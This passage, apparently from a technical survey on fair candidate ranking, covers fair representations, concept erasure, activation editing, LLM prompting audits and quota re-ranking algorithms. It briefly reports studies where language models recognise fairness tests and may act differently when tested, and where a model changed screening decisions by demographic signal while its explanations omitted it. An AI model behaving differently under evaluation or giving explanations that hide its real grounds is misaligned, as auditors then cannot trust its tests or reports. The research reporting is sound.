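$$L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y,$$

where $L_z$ is the difference between the groups in how often they map to each prototype, $L_x$ is the distance between the new features and the originals, and $L_y$ is the error in predicting the label. The developer chooses the three multipliers. A later method, iFair, replaces the group term with a condition on individuals: applicants who are close together once the protected attribute is left out must stay close in the new representation. CIF-Rank starts from a causal model. It estimates how much gender affects each feature and score, directly and through other features,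 and then shifts every candidate's data to what they would be in a reference group.

Rus, Yates and de Rijke (*A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People*, 2024) tested all three on XING profiles for 44 job titles and on web biographies (the BIOS dataset) for 28 occupations. They transformed the training data, trained a ranking model without gender as a feature, and examined the top 10 for each occupation. For comparison, they included FA\*IR, the re-ranking rule that uses a target share $p$ to set a minimum number of protected candidates in every prefix.

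| Method | Protected group in top 10, XING | Protected group in top 10, BIOS | Ranking quality, XING | Ranking quality, BIOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30% | 20% | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| CIF-Rank | 32% | 22% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| LFR | 32% | 26% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| iFair | 30% | 27% | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| FA\*IR, $p=0.5$ | 38% | 33% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| FA\*IR, $p=0.9$ | 38% | 77% | 0.93 | 0.90 |

On average, the three model-side methods raised the protected group's share by between zero and seven percentage points, and FA\*IR with a target of one half raised it by 8 and 13. A measure of individual fairness barely changed under any method. On XING, however, the share of the already over-represented group increased in 17 of the 44 occupations under CIF-Rank, 17 under LFR and 20 under iFair. Rus and colleagues found that for some occupations the bias in the training data ran in the opposite direction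 from the bias in the test data, so CIF-Rank corrected in the wrong direction. For others, the change in the training data was too small for the ranking model to learn.

The table's quality columns report NDCG, which equals 1 when the highest-scoring candidates come first. On XING, FA\*IR reaches 0.98 and the untreated model 0.57. Re-ranking can't normally improve a model's order that much, so FA\*IR probably started from the true scores. On BIOS, the "true" scores came from word associations that Rus and colleagues chose because they contain stereotypes, so LFR and iFair may have lost some quality there only because their rankings moved away from biased scores. Neither LFR nor iFair needs to know a new candidate's gender, an advantage the table doesn't show.

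### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training pursues the same independence with two models. The main model turns an application into a representation and uses it to predict who is qualified. A second model, the adversary, tries to predict the applicant's sex from that representation. As the adversary improves, the training procedure adjusts the representation to make the adversary's task harder. With $f$ for the main model and $h$ for the adversary, the objective is

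$$\min_f \max_h \;\; \text{error}_Y(f) - \lambda\,\text{error}_A(h, f),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much hiding the attribute matters relative to predicting qualification.

If no adversary can predict sex from the representation better than chance, the representation is independent of sex, and decisions based on it satisfy demographic parity. In practice, training shows only that one particular adversary failed. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Elazar and Goldberg in which a newly trained adversary could often recover the information that the first had missed.

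In constrained training, the developer picks the most accurate model whose gap between groups stays below a limit, such as two percentage points. The gap can be a difference in selection rates, in true positive rates or, for models that learn to rank, in exposure. Like the penalty on unequal outputs, the limit applies only during training, so the gap may be larger among new applicants.

The fairness criterion can also be used as a reward in training. In *Foundation Models at Work*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite job descriptions, rewarding it when a matching engine returned candidates whose distribution of gender and location was closer to a target. The method changes the job descriptions given to the matching engine but not the engine itself.

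### Linear concept erasure

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so some methods edit the representations inside a trained one. A neural network represents a text as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Belrose and colleagues proved that a linear predictor, which takes a weighted sum of those numbers, can predict the protected attribute no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average point.

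Their method, LEACE, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu).$$

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the overall average $\mu$, rescales the data with $W$ so that it varies equally in all directions, and uses $P$ to pick out the part along the difference between the groups. It then undoes the rescaling with $W^{+}$ and subtracts the result from the original $x$. For an attribute with two groups, this removes one direction.

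The guarantee is weaker than independence. Every linear score will have the same average for men and women, but selection rates depend on the whole distribution of scores. Suppose half the men score 40, half score 80, and all the women score 60. The averages match, but a cut-off of 70 selects half the men and none of the women.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on a model that predicts people's professions from short biographies. Erasing gender from the model's representations lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and cut the typical gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier to the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158, apparently because the classifier used other information that reproduced much of the disparity. Testing the erased representation therefore doesn't replace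 testing the finished screening model.

LEACE equalises the averages over everyone, which is the linear counterpart of demographic parity. The counterpart of equalized odds would be equal averages among the qualified and equal averages among the unqualified. In the pool of 200, no useful linear score can have both. Let $s_1$ be the average score of qualified applicants and $s_0$ that of unqualified applicants, the same for both sexes. Half the men and a quarter of the women are qualified, so the difference between the men's average and the women's is

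$$(0.5\,s_1 + 0.5\,s_0) - (0.25\,s_1 + 0.75\,s_0) = 0.25\,(s_1 - s_0).$$

This is zero only if $s_1 = s_0$, in which case the score doesn't distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones on average. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved the general result for any task and attribute that are statistically associated. When they ran LEACE on face photographs with four image models, the erased attribute was still detectable in all four among pictures with the same task label. Their alternative erases the attribute separately within each label, and on chest X-rays it recovered most of the accuracy LEACE had lost. An employer would have to choose between parity and equalized odds before erasing anything.

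Nonlinear predictors can still recover an attribute after linear erasure, and most modern scoring models are nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear predictor from doing so without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

A model's output can also change while the attribute remains fully recoverable from its internal representation. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a test on the language model Llama-2-7B in which adding a fixed vector to the representation made words of the opposite gender more likely 93% of the time. Newly trained probes, small models that read an attribute from a representation, could still recover the original gender 99% of the time, compared with 78% before the change. The paper's own nonlinear method reduced the probes' success rate to 63%, but accuracy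 in identifying the person's profession fell by 6.7 points.

Erasing race and gender also can't stop a model from reranking candidates over résumé edits that have little to do with either. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied four models that rank résumés by how close their representations are to that of the job posting. Changing the name on a top-five résumé to signal another race or gender pushed it out of the top five 46% of the time on average. But trivial edits, such as a few typos or different line breaks, sometimes had effects of similar size.

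### Instructions to a language model

An employer that screens with a language model can tell it to ignore race and sex. This takes almost no effort and requires no access to the model's internals, but it is not guaranteed to work. Whether it helps depends partly on what bias the model already had.

That bias has changed direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on about 24,000 pairs of profiles for real American job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5, from 2023, recommended White-named candidates for a phone screen 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that a field experiment had found among large American employers. The thirteen models released since 2024 showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black-named candidates,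 of up to 3.01 points. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either race or gender.

Post-training, the stage where developers teach a model to follow instructions and human norms, seems to cause much of the demographic bias in models' screening decisions. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten models before and after this stage. Post-training made the advantages of female and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. Across all the post-trained models in the study, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more likely than White ones, and disabled candidates 6%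 less likely than others. Before post-training, the models showed little demographic bias, but qualifications also had almost no effect on their decisions, so they were hardly better screeners.

Given both audits, correcting a model by adding points for the group one expects it to disfavour is risky, because for many recent models this would widen the gap. Instructing the model to ignore the attribute at least doesn't require the employer to know which group it disfavours.

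Such instructions work in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried four of them, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. They used real IT résumés and changed only the names to signal race and gender. When the instructions were added to a bare prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

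They then made the prompt more like one an employer would write by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even with the anti-bias instructions still in place, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. For single instructions the gap reached 15 points. Mistral Small's gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 points to 11. With a description of Meta's culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

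Asking for reasons didn't solve the problem either. In the Meta setting, the gap vanished when the models had to give reasons before answering, but it came back when the prompt also required a top-10% candidate. In 63 cases Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on a résumé when only the demographic signal changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In Tan and colleagues' audit of nameless résumés, asking for a brief rationale slightly widened the average gap between groups, though the effect varied by model.

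Newer models may be less biased, but it is getting harder to tell. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found no difference between Black and White candidates that remained significant after statistical correction in any of three recent models. However, when asked to classify the task, all three labelled an undisguised comparison as a fairness test every time, and a disguised one between 48% and 100% of the time. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary screening.

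### Editing a language model's activations

Karvonen and Marks's own remedy works on activations, the numbers that a language model computes at each of its layers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Their method is affine concept editing. At each layer, and separately for race and gender, it has four steps:

1. Run the model on texts that differ in the attribute, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages $r_+$ and $r_-$.
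2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each component by its standard deviation $\sigma$ (plus a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero), and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction $u$ in which the groups differ:

$$u = \frac{\tilde d}{\lVert \tilde d \rVert}, \qquad \tilde d = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma + \epsilon}.$$

3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

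$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle r_+, u\rangle + \langle r_-, u\rangle\big),$$

where $\langle r, u\rangle$ measures how far $r$ lies along $u$.

4. When the model reads a real résumé, move every activation $v$ to the midpoint:

$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - b\big)\,u.$$

If the White average lies at 3 along the race direction and the Black average at 1, the midpoint is 2. Résumés at 2.8 and 0.9 both move to 2, and the rest of the activation stays the same. When race and gender are edited together, this is exact only if their directions are perpendicular. Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint because moving every résumé to zero along the direction damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

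In tests on four models whose internals are public (Mistral Small, Gemma-2 and two sizes of Gemma-3), the edit brought the gaps to under 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually to under one. Although the directions came from short synthetic scenarios, the edit also worked on real résumés and unfamiliar prompts.

The edit also worked in one experiment where the résumés had no names but included a proxy for race, an alumni group at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The unedited models favoured the historically Black colleges, and the edit removed most of this gap, although the researchers had derived the race direction without any college names.

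The side effects were modest. On MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, Mistral Small and Gemma-2 lost less than half a percentage point, and the two Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. In settings that had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%.

This is good evidence that the edit works, but no theorem guarantees it. Dividing by $\sigma$ in step 2 tilts $u$ away from the line between the two averages, so the averages may still differ after the edit, and even LEACE's limited guarantee doesn't apply. The tests covered only two races and two genders, and most of the prompts had no detailed job description. An employer that rents a closed model can't use the method because it can't access the activations.

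Interview rates can also be equal across demographic groups while a model's internal signals differ. In a hiring test, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups. But an internal signal of expertise did differ between them, and hiring decisions changed when the researchers strengthened or weakened it. A new prompt might turn such a difference into a gap in decisions.

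Karvonen and Marks measured whether a decision changes when a name or college changes, which is a partial test of counterfactual invariance. A model that rejected everyone with a career gap would pass this test, even though its four-fifths ratio on the pool of 200 would be 0.74, because both résumés in a pair have the same work history. Full counterfactual invariance also covers proxies, so it would rule out such a model, but it doesn't guarantee any particular selection rate, as the example of the anonymous work-sample test showed.

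## Constraining the ranking or shortlist

An output constraint can guarantee eight women on a list of 20 if the employer knows which applicants are women. Separate cut-off scores for men and women can set how many of each make the list. Re-ranking methods also control the order, which matters if a recruiter stops reading halfway down.

### Group-specific thresholds

Cut-offs of 74 for men and 68 for women gave the employer in the example 12 men and 8 women. The right cut-offs depend on the fairness criterion. Demographic parity requires cut-offs that select the same share of each group, here 10%. For equal opportunity, they must select the same share of each group's qualified members, a share the employer can only estimate from past applicants whose qualifications it knows.

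Every quota that keeps the model's order within each group is equivalent to a separate score cut-off for each group. In the FA\*IR paper, Zehlike and colleagues prove that the number of people from each group determines who is on such a list. For example, a shortlist of 20 with eight women must contain the eight highest-scoring women and the 12 highest-scoring men. Two re-ranking methods that keep this order will therefore pick the same 20 people if they pick the same number of women, though they may list them in a different order.

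Cut-offs are useful when an employer reviews applications as they arrive, because it can't yet know who the eighth-best woman will be. It can apply the cut-offs from last year's pool to each new applicant immediately. But this doesn't guarantee eight women. If this year's women score a few points lower, fewer of them will reach 68.

Cut-offs also don't carry over from one model to another. *Can AI Judge You?* found the cut-off score, out of 100, that best reproduced each of four language models' own yes-or-no shortlisting decisions, and these cut-offs ranged from 53 to 73.

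### DetGreedy: a minimum and maximum at every position

DetGreedy, the method that LinkedIn chose for its recruiter search, builds a list from the top down. It enforces the strict limits given earlier: between $\lfloor p_a i \rfloor$ and $\lceil p_a i \rceil$ members of a group with target share $p_a$ in the first $i$ places. At each position, it applies two rules:

1. If any group would fall below its minimum, place the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups in that situation.
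2. Otherwise, place the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that are still below their maximum.

For example, the target might be 60% men and 40% women, and the candidates might be four men who score 0.95, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.90 and two women who score 0.89 and 0.84.

| Position | Men allowed so far | Women allowed so far | Who gets the place | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Man, 0.95 | Highest score |
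| 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | Man, 0.93 | Highest score |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | Woman, 0.89 | Women are below their minimum |
| 4 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | Man, 0.91 | Highest score |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | Woman, 0.84 | Women are below their minimum |

Sorting by score alone would put all four men first and the woman with 0.89 fifth. DetGreedy moves her up to third and puts the woman with 0.84 fifth. The total score of the five falls only from 4.58 to 4.52, but the man with 0.90 loses his place to someone who scored 0.06 less.

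DetGreedy doesn't look ahead, but Geyik and colleagues prove that with two or three groups it always meets every minimum, provided that no group runs out of candidates. With two groups, the method could fail only if both needed the same place to meet their minimums. Each group would then have exactly its share of the places filled so far, rounded down. Both shares would have lost a fraction in rounding, so they would add up to less than the number of places filled. This can't happen, because everyone on the list belongs to one of the two groups.

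With four groups, DetGreedy can miss a group's minimum. Suppose the targets are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the two highest scorers come from the two small groups. DetGreedy ranks them first and second, which the maximums allow. Both large groups are due their first member by position 3, but one of them won't get it until position 4.

The same paper offers an alternative, DetConstSort, that meets the minimums for any number of groups. It adds a candidate only when a group's minimum goes up. It then moves that candidate up past lower scorers, as long as nobody drops below the last position that their own group's minimum allows. Geyik and colleagues compared the methods on a million simulated ranking tasks for each number of groups from two to ten. DetGreedy did best at keeping high scorers near the top, but from four groups upwards it missed more of the minimums as the number of groups grew,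 while DetConstSort missed none.

### FA\*IR: a statistical test on every prefix

DetGreedy treats a shortfall of one person as a violation, even in a list of five. FA\*IR makes allowance for chance. It compares the list with one produced by a biased coin that gives each place to the protected group with probability $p$. If the first $i$ places include $y$ members of that group, the prefix passes when

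$$F(y;\, i, p) = \sum_{j=0}^{y} \binom{i}{j} p^j (1-p)^{i-j} > \alpha,$$

where $F$ is the probability that the coin would produce $y$ members or fewer, and $\alpha$ is the significance level, typically 10%.

With a target of 40% women, a list that opens with four men passes, because the coin would produce that run 13% of the time ($0.6^4$). A fifth man in a row would make the list fail, because the probability drops to 8%. The six candidates from the DetGreedy example need no re-ranking under FA\*IR, since sorting by score already puts a woman fifth.

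When a list fails, the algorithm rebuilds it. It first computes the minimum number of protected candidates for every prefix. Then it fills the places in order, taking the best remaining protected candidate if the minimum requires one and the best remaining candidate from any group otherwise. There is no maximum, so protected candidates who score well enough can take every place. In *FAIRSEARCH*, Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues (2020) released the algorithm as free software for the search engine Elasticsearch. The software stores the table of minimums there so that later searches can reuse it.

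Testing every prefix makes a fair list more likely to be rejected, because a list of 20 gets 20 tests and has some chance of failing each one. With a 40% target and a 10% level for each test, a list made by the coin fails at least one test about 18% of the time. Zehlike and colleagues therefore lower the level of the individual tests until the overall failure rate is 10%. For a list of 100 with a 40% target, each test has to use a level of 2.2%. This lowers the minimums and makes the rule more lenient. For short lists, there may be no level that gives exactly 10%, because the counts are whole numbers, and they found none for a list of 40 with this target. *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (2020) improves the correction and covers the case of two protected groups.

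The coin is also a slightly wrong model of a real pool. Its probability stays at 40% throughout, whereas each man who goes on the list raises the share of women among the people left. Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *hyperFA\*IR*, replace the binomial distribution with the hypergeometric one, which describes draws from a finite pool without replacement. For the pool of 120 men and 80 women, the probability of $y$ women in the first $i$ places is

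$$\Pr(Y_i = y) = \frac{\binom{80}{y}\binom{120}{i-y}}{\binom{200}{i}}.$$

For a shortlist of 20, the correction makes almost no difference. The chance of five women or fewer is 11.3% instead of 12.6%, so a single test at the 10% level still requires five. If the employer instead sent 100 of the 200 applicants to the next stage, the binomial test would require 34 women and the hypergeometric test 36. As a rule of thumb, the two tests diverge once the shortlist includes more than a tenth of the pool. They also diverge when one group is very small.

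The 20 tests depend on one another in a complicated way, so Cartier van Dissel and colleagues find the corrected level by simulation. They shuffle the pool many times, record the least likely prefix in each shuffle, and choose the level at which 10% of the shuffles fail. The basic version tests whether a list looks like a random draw from the pool, so its target is the pool's make-up. For any other target, such as equal numbers of men and women from a pool with few women, they weight the draw.

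Their test can also find a problem at the bottom of a ranking. In one group of university students ranked by grades, about the bottom 30% were all men. The hypergeometric test flagged this ranking, but the binomial test did not.

### Dividing up exposure

DetGreedy and FA\*IR both count people, which makes sense if the aim is representation. Singh and Joachims constrain exposure directly. Their method chooses the placement probabilities $P_{ij}$ in the exposure formula to maximise the expected usefulness of the ranking:

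$$\max_P \; \sum_{i}\sum_{j} P_{ij}\, u_i\, v_j,$$

where $u_i$ is the candidate's relevance and $v_j$ is again the attention at rank $j$. Every row and column of the table $P$ has to add up to 1, because each candidate gets exactly one rank and each rank exactly one candidate. The fairness constraint is one more equation:

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\sum_j P_{ij}\, v_j \;=\; \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W}\sum_j P_{ij}\, v_j,$$

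where $M$ is the set of men and $W$ the set of women. It says that the average man and the average woman get the same exposure. Since everything is linear in $P$, standard software can find the best solution. The same programme can instead make exposure, or the expected number of clicks, proportional to each group's average relevance.

The solution is a table of probabilities, but a recruiter needs a single ranked list. By a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, any such table is a weighted mixture of ordinary rankings, so the system draws one of those rankings at random according to the weights.

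Equal exposure often requires randomness. With three men and three women, no single order achieves it, because under the usual logarithmic discount the group in first place gets more exposure. Flipping a coin between two orders equalises exposure exactly. One order is man, woman, woman, woman, man, man, and the other swaps the sexes, so each sex holds positions 1, 5 and 6 half the time and positions 2, 3 and 4 the other half. The programme searches all such mixtures for the most useful one. For Singh and Joachims's six applicants, whose relevance is nearly equal, the best mixture uses two rankings and lowers the measure of usefulness by only 0.4%. They point out that if the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the constraint would produce the same ranking, in which roughly every second person is unsuitable.

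The guarantee holds on average over many viewings, which suits a platform where hundreds of employers run the same search. It is much less useful for one vacancy with one recruiter, who sees a single draw and may well get the order that favours men. A new order at each visit would confuse the recruiter, so Singh and Joachims suggest fixing the draw for each user. Ranking 200 applicants also means solving for 40,000 probabilities, and Geyik and colleagues doubted that a live search engine could do this quickly enough.

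### Choosing the target distribution

None of these methods can determine what share of women is right. Zehlike and colleagues say their algorithm can't determine whether the original imbalance was justified, so the user has to supply $p$, which may come from a law or policy. Their examples are Spain's requirement that women make up 40% of the candidates in larger voting districts and a goal of 12% for workers with disabilities in US federal agencies. Without such a law or policy, the employer has to choose which population the shortlist should resemble, and that choice determines which fairness criterion the shortlist meets.

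- If the target is the make-up of the applicant pool, 60% men and 40% women, the shortlist has 12 men and 8 women and meets demographic parity.
- If the target is the make-up of the qualified pool, 60 men and 20 women, the shortlist has 15 men and 5 women and, if everyone on it is qualified, meets equal opportunity.

The original shortlist already had 15 men and 5 women. With the qualified pool as the target, DetGreedy would keep the same 20 people and at most reorder them so that a woman appeared by position 4, another by position 8, and so on.

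The link between the qualified pool and equal opportunity depends on how well the model picks qualified people in each group. Let $n_a$ be the number of people shortlisted from group $a$, $\text{PPV}_a$ the share of them who are qualified, and $q_a$ the number of qualified people in the group. Then

$$\text{TPR}_a = \frac{n_a \cdot \text{PPV}_a}{q_a}.$$

The target makes $n_a / q_a$ the same for every group, so the true positive rates are equal only if precision is equal too. Suppose that 12 of the 15 shortlisted men are qualified but only 2 of the 5 shortlisted women, because the model is worse at identifying qualified women. The shortlist then includes 20% of the qualified men and 10% of the qualified women, although it matches the target exactly.

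Geyik and colleagues avoid this difficulty at LinkedIn by counting everyone who matches the recruiter's search criteria as qualified. Everyone in the results is then qualified by definition, so meeting the target gives both equal opportunity and equalized odds. This guarantee depends on the criteria. If a recruiter asks for ten years of unbroken experience, women with a career gap are excluded before the target is computed, which lowers the target for women.

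### What a constraint leaves alone

Like cut-offs, DetGreedy and FA\*IR preserve the model's order within each group. This makes them easy to defend to applicants, but it also leaves any ranking mistakes within a group uncorrected.

Some scoring errors don't change the order of candidates within a group. If the model takes six points off every woman's score, the women are still ranked correctly among themselves, and a cut-off six points lower for women fully corrects the error. If it takes twelve points off half of the women, the average penalty is the same, but the wrong women get the highest scores, and they would still fill the places if eight were reserved for women.

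In an extreme case, the scores might be unrelated to which women are qualified. Twenty of the 80 women are qualified, so the top eight would include two qualified women on average, the same as a random draw. Demographic parity would still hold exactly, and the ranking would still meet the minimum at every prefix.

Some of these mistakes have nothing to do with group membership. *Can AI Judge You?* tested four language models on pairs of résumés in which one candidate was stronger by design, and ran each pair in both orders. All four chose the stronger candidate more often when that résumé came second, Nemotron-3-Ultra by 58% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 45%. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models chose the weaker candidate more than half the time.

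The researchers also tested lists of four résumés in all 24 possible orders. The strongest candidate was the most likely to be chosen overall, but their chance was highest when their résumé came last and fell as the résumé moved toward the top.

An employer that ranks candidates by such comparisons could meet any quota for women while the order of the files still determines which women are selected. If the files are in order of arrival, the women who applied late have an advantage. Checking a group constraint wouldn't reveal this, because the shortlist has the required numbers of men and women regardless of file order. The employer would have to fix the comparison itself, for instance by running each pair in both orders or by having the model score one résumé at a time.

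### When the employer has to guess the group

Many organisations don't have the group information these methods need. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting on the job board Jobindex, had to infer the gender of many job seekers. It assigned them the most common gender for their first name, based on about 600,000 cases in which people had stated their gender. LinkedIn runs its version of DetGreedy on gender labels it infers from first names and pronouns.

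A few labeling errors near the top of the ranking can make the shortlist violate the constraint. If the software wrongly labels two of the highest-scoring men as women, they take two of the eight places reserved for women, and the shortlist actually has 14 men and 6 women. This lowers the four-fifths ratio from 1 to 0.64. An audit that uses the same labels will still count eight women.

In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested this with DetConstSort and five systems that guess race or gender from names or photographs. Using these guesses, they re-ranked three real lists (3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 horse riders) and compared the results with re-rankings that used self-reported gender and human judgements of race.

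The results were worst for the chess data, where every re-ranking based on guessed demographics was much less fair than the one based on the better data, and one was less fair than the original list. Some of the name-based systems labelled high-scoring Asian men as women, so the algorithm counted them as women already near the top and did less to move actual women up. One system also labelled 17 White and Asian men as Hispanic and three Hispanic men as White, and Hispanic men ended up with less representation than in the original list.

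Among the founders, all five people whom the systems identified as Hispanic men were White or Asian. The re-rankings of the riders came closer to the fair version overall, but they under-represented Hispanic men, which the original list had not done. In the chess case, the usual measure of ranking quality hardly changed whether or not the re-ranking had worked, so it couldn't be used to detect failures. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't feed guessed attributes to these algorithms unless the guesses are extremely accurate.

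One response is to use each candidate's probability of belonging to each group instead of a guessed label. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, use these probabilities to constrain the expected number of candidates from each group. A candidate who is a woman with probability 0.9 adds 0.9 to the expected number of women. A shortlist with eight such candidates and twelve whose probability is 0.1 therefore has 8.4 women in expectation. The actual number will vary around that, with a standard deviation of 1.3.

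Because of this variation, the method has to loosen its limits, and it loosens them most for short lists. When the aim is equal numbers from two groups, the limit at position $k$ grows by a factor of roughly $1 + 1/\sqrt{k}$:

| Places | Strict limit per group | Approximate loosened limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 10 | 12 |
| 100 | 50 | 55 |

Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that no method can do much better. For example, if two candidates each have an even chance of being a woman, they will be the same sex half the time, and no algorithm given only the probabilities can prevent this. In their experiments, the method achieved 2% to 10% higher fairness than existing algorithms could. Some experiments used probabilities from off-the-shelf classifiers that weren't well calibrated.

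The guarantee assumes that the probabilities are correct and that people's group memberships are independent of one another. The probabilities also have to be correct for high scorers in particular. Half of all people named Alex may be women, but if most high scorers are men, a high scorer named Alex is probably a man. A name table built from the general population would then overestimate the number of women at the top of the list.

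The alternative, which Ghosh and colleagues prefer, is to ask applicants, with care over which categories the form offers and whether people have reason to fear misuse of their answers. Some applicants will decline to answer. Geyik and colleagues add that applicants may have an incentive to give false answers once the ranking depends on them. They leave the design of a system that handles this to future work.

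### Intersecting groups and short lists

A shortlist can meet a target for sex and a separate target for ethnicity and still have no women from ethnic minorities, if all its minority candidates are men. Geyik and colleagues handle this by treating every combination as a separate group. Two sexes and two ethnic groups make four combinations, but DetGreedy's guarantee covers only up to three. An employer who needs every minimum met would therefore have to use DetConstSort.

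Splitting the pool also makes the groups small, and a small group gets little protection in a short list. A group of 8 people among 200 has a 4% share, so its minimum stays at zero until position 25, and DetGreedy could leave it out of a shortlist of 20. FA\*IR is more lenient and can leave out even a group with a 10% share, because random draws would leave that group out of the shortlist 12% of the time.

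Keeping the targets separate avoids tiny groups but makes the calculation much harder, because one person counts towards several targets. *Optimal Fair Ranking*, by Parletta and Napoli, examines two algorithms for the general problem. The fast algorithm fills each place with the best candidate the limits allow, but it is guaranteed to find the best list only when each person counts towards a single limit and all the limits are maximums. The exact algorithm handles overlapping groups, but its running time grows as $m^t$ for a list of $m$ places and $t$ combinations of attributes. With 20 places, four combinations give 160,000 cases and eight give about 26 billion. Parletta and Napoli consider it impractical for more than two or three attributes. In general, even checking whether any list satisfies all the targets is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

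Very short lists can fail the four-fifths test even with only two groups. In the pool of 120 men and 80 women, the best ratio for a shortlist of three comes from choosing two men and one woman. Their selection rates are 1.67% and 1.25%, so the ratio is 0.75 and the list fails. From this pool, no mix of men and women can pass if the list has fewer than five places, or exactly six. With five places, three men and two women give a ratio of exactly 1. An employer that fills one post at a time from shortlists of four can meet such a criterion only over several vacancies. If the pools are alike, alternating between lists with one woman and lists with two gives a combined ratio of 0.9.

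## Is adjusting the output always at least as good?

Quotas and cut-offs can't correct the model's order within a group, so one might expect a retrained model to produce a better shortlist. If four conditions hold, it can't:

1. The fairness criterion depends only on who is selected, who is qualified and which group each person belongs to.
2. The score is the best possible estimate of each applicant's chance of being qualified, given everything the employer knows about that person.
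3. The employer may use group membership when it decides.
4. The records of who is qualified are right.

The best rule that meets the criterion is then to use a separate cut-off on that score for each group. "Best" means that no other such rule has a lower expected loss from mistakes or, when there are 20 places to fill, that no other such rule finds more qualified people on average.

Because of the first condition, the argument covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not individual fairness or counterfactual invariance.

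### Why cut-offs are enough

The main step is a proof by Hardt and colleagues that a rule using only score and group can match a retrained model's error rates, and therefore its result on the fairness criterion, if the original score is the best possible estimate of an applicant's chance of being qualified. Suppose the retrained model reads whole applications and selects half of the women whose original score is 0.7. Under that condition, 70% of these women are qualified, and nothing else in their applications helps to tell which ones. Selecting half of them by lottery would therefore give the same number of qualified women on average. The same is true at every score and in every group.

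The employer can then improve on the lottery by preferring higher scores. Under demographic parity, replacing a selected woman who scores 0.5 with an unselected woman who scores 0.7 leaves the number of women selected unchanged and adds 0.2 qualified women on average. Repeating such swaps leads to a cut-off score. Equal opportunity instead fixes the number of qualified women selected, so it needs a different exchange. Seven women who score 0.5 include 3.5 qualified women on average, and so do five women who score 0.7. Replacing the seven with the five keeps the women's true positive rate the same and frees two places.

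*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar exchange to prove the result for equal false positive rates, in the setting of courts that detain defendants before trial. It also shows that cut-offs remain the best rule when the court detains a fixed number of people, which is the same problem as filling a fixed number of places on a shortlist.

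Equalized odds is harder to meet because both error rates have to match. Each cut-off gives a group one pair of true and false positive rates, and the two groups may have no useful pair in common. Hardt and colleagues solve this by making some decisions at random. If the model predicts better for men than for women, the employer sets two cut-offs for men, accepts everyone above the higher one, rejects everyone below the lower one and decides at random for those in between. This reduces the accuracy of the decisions about men until they are no better than those about women.

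The proof covers models trained on reweighed data, against an adversary, or with a fairness penalty, as long as they use the same information about applicants. But if the employer adds new information, such as a work-sample test, the best possible estimate changes, and a model that uses the test can outperform any cut-off on the old scores.

Even the best rule that meets a fairness criterion can lead to noticeably worse outcomes than a rule without that constraint. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effect for 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, assuming that the court detained 30% of them. Compared with using one cut-off for everyone, requiring equal detention rates for black and white defendants would have raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%, and requiring equal false positive rates would have raised it by an estimated 7%.

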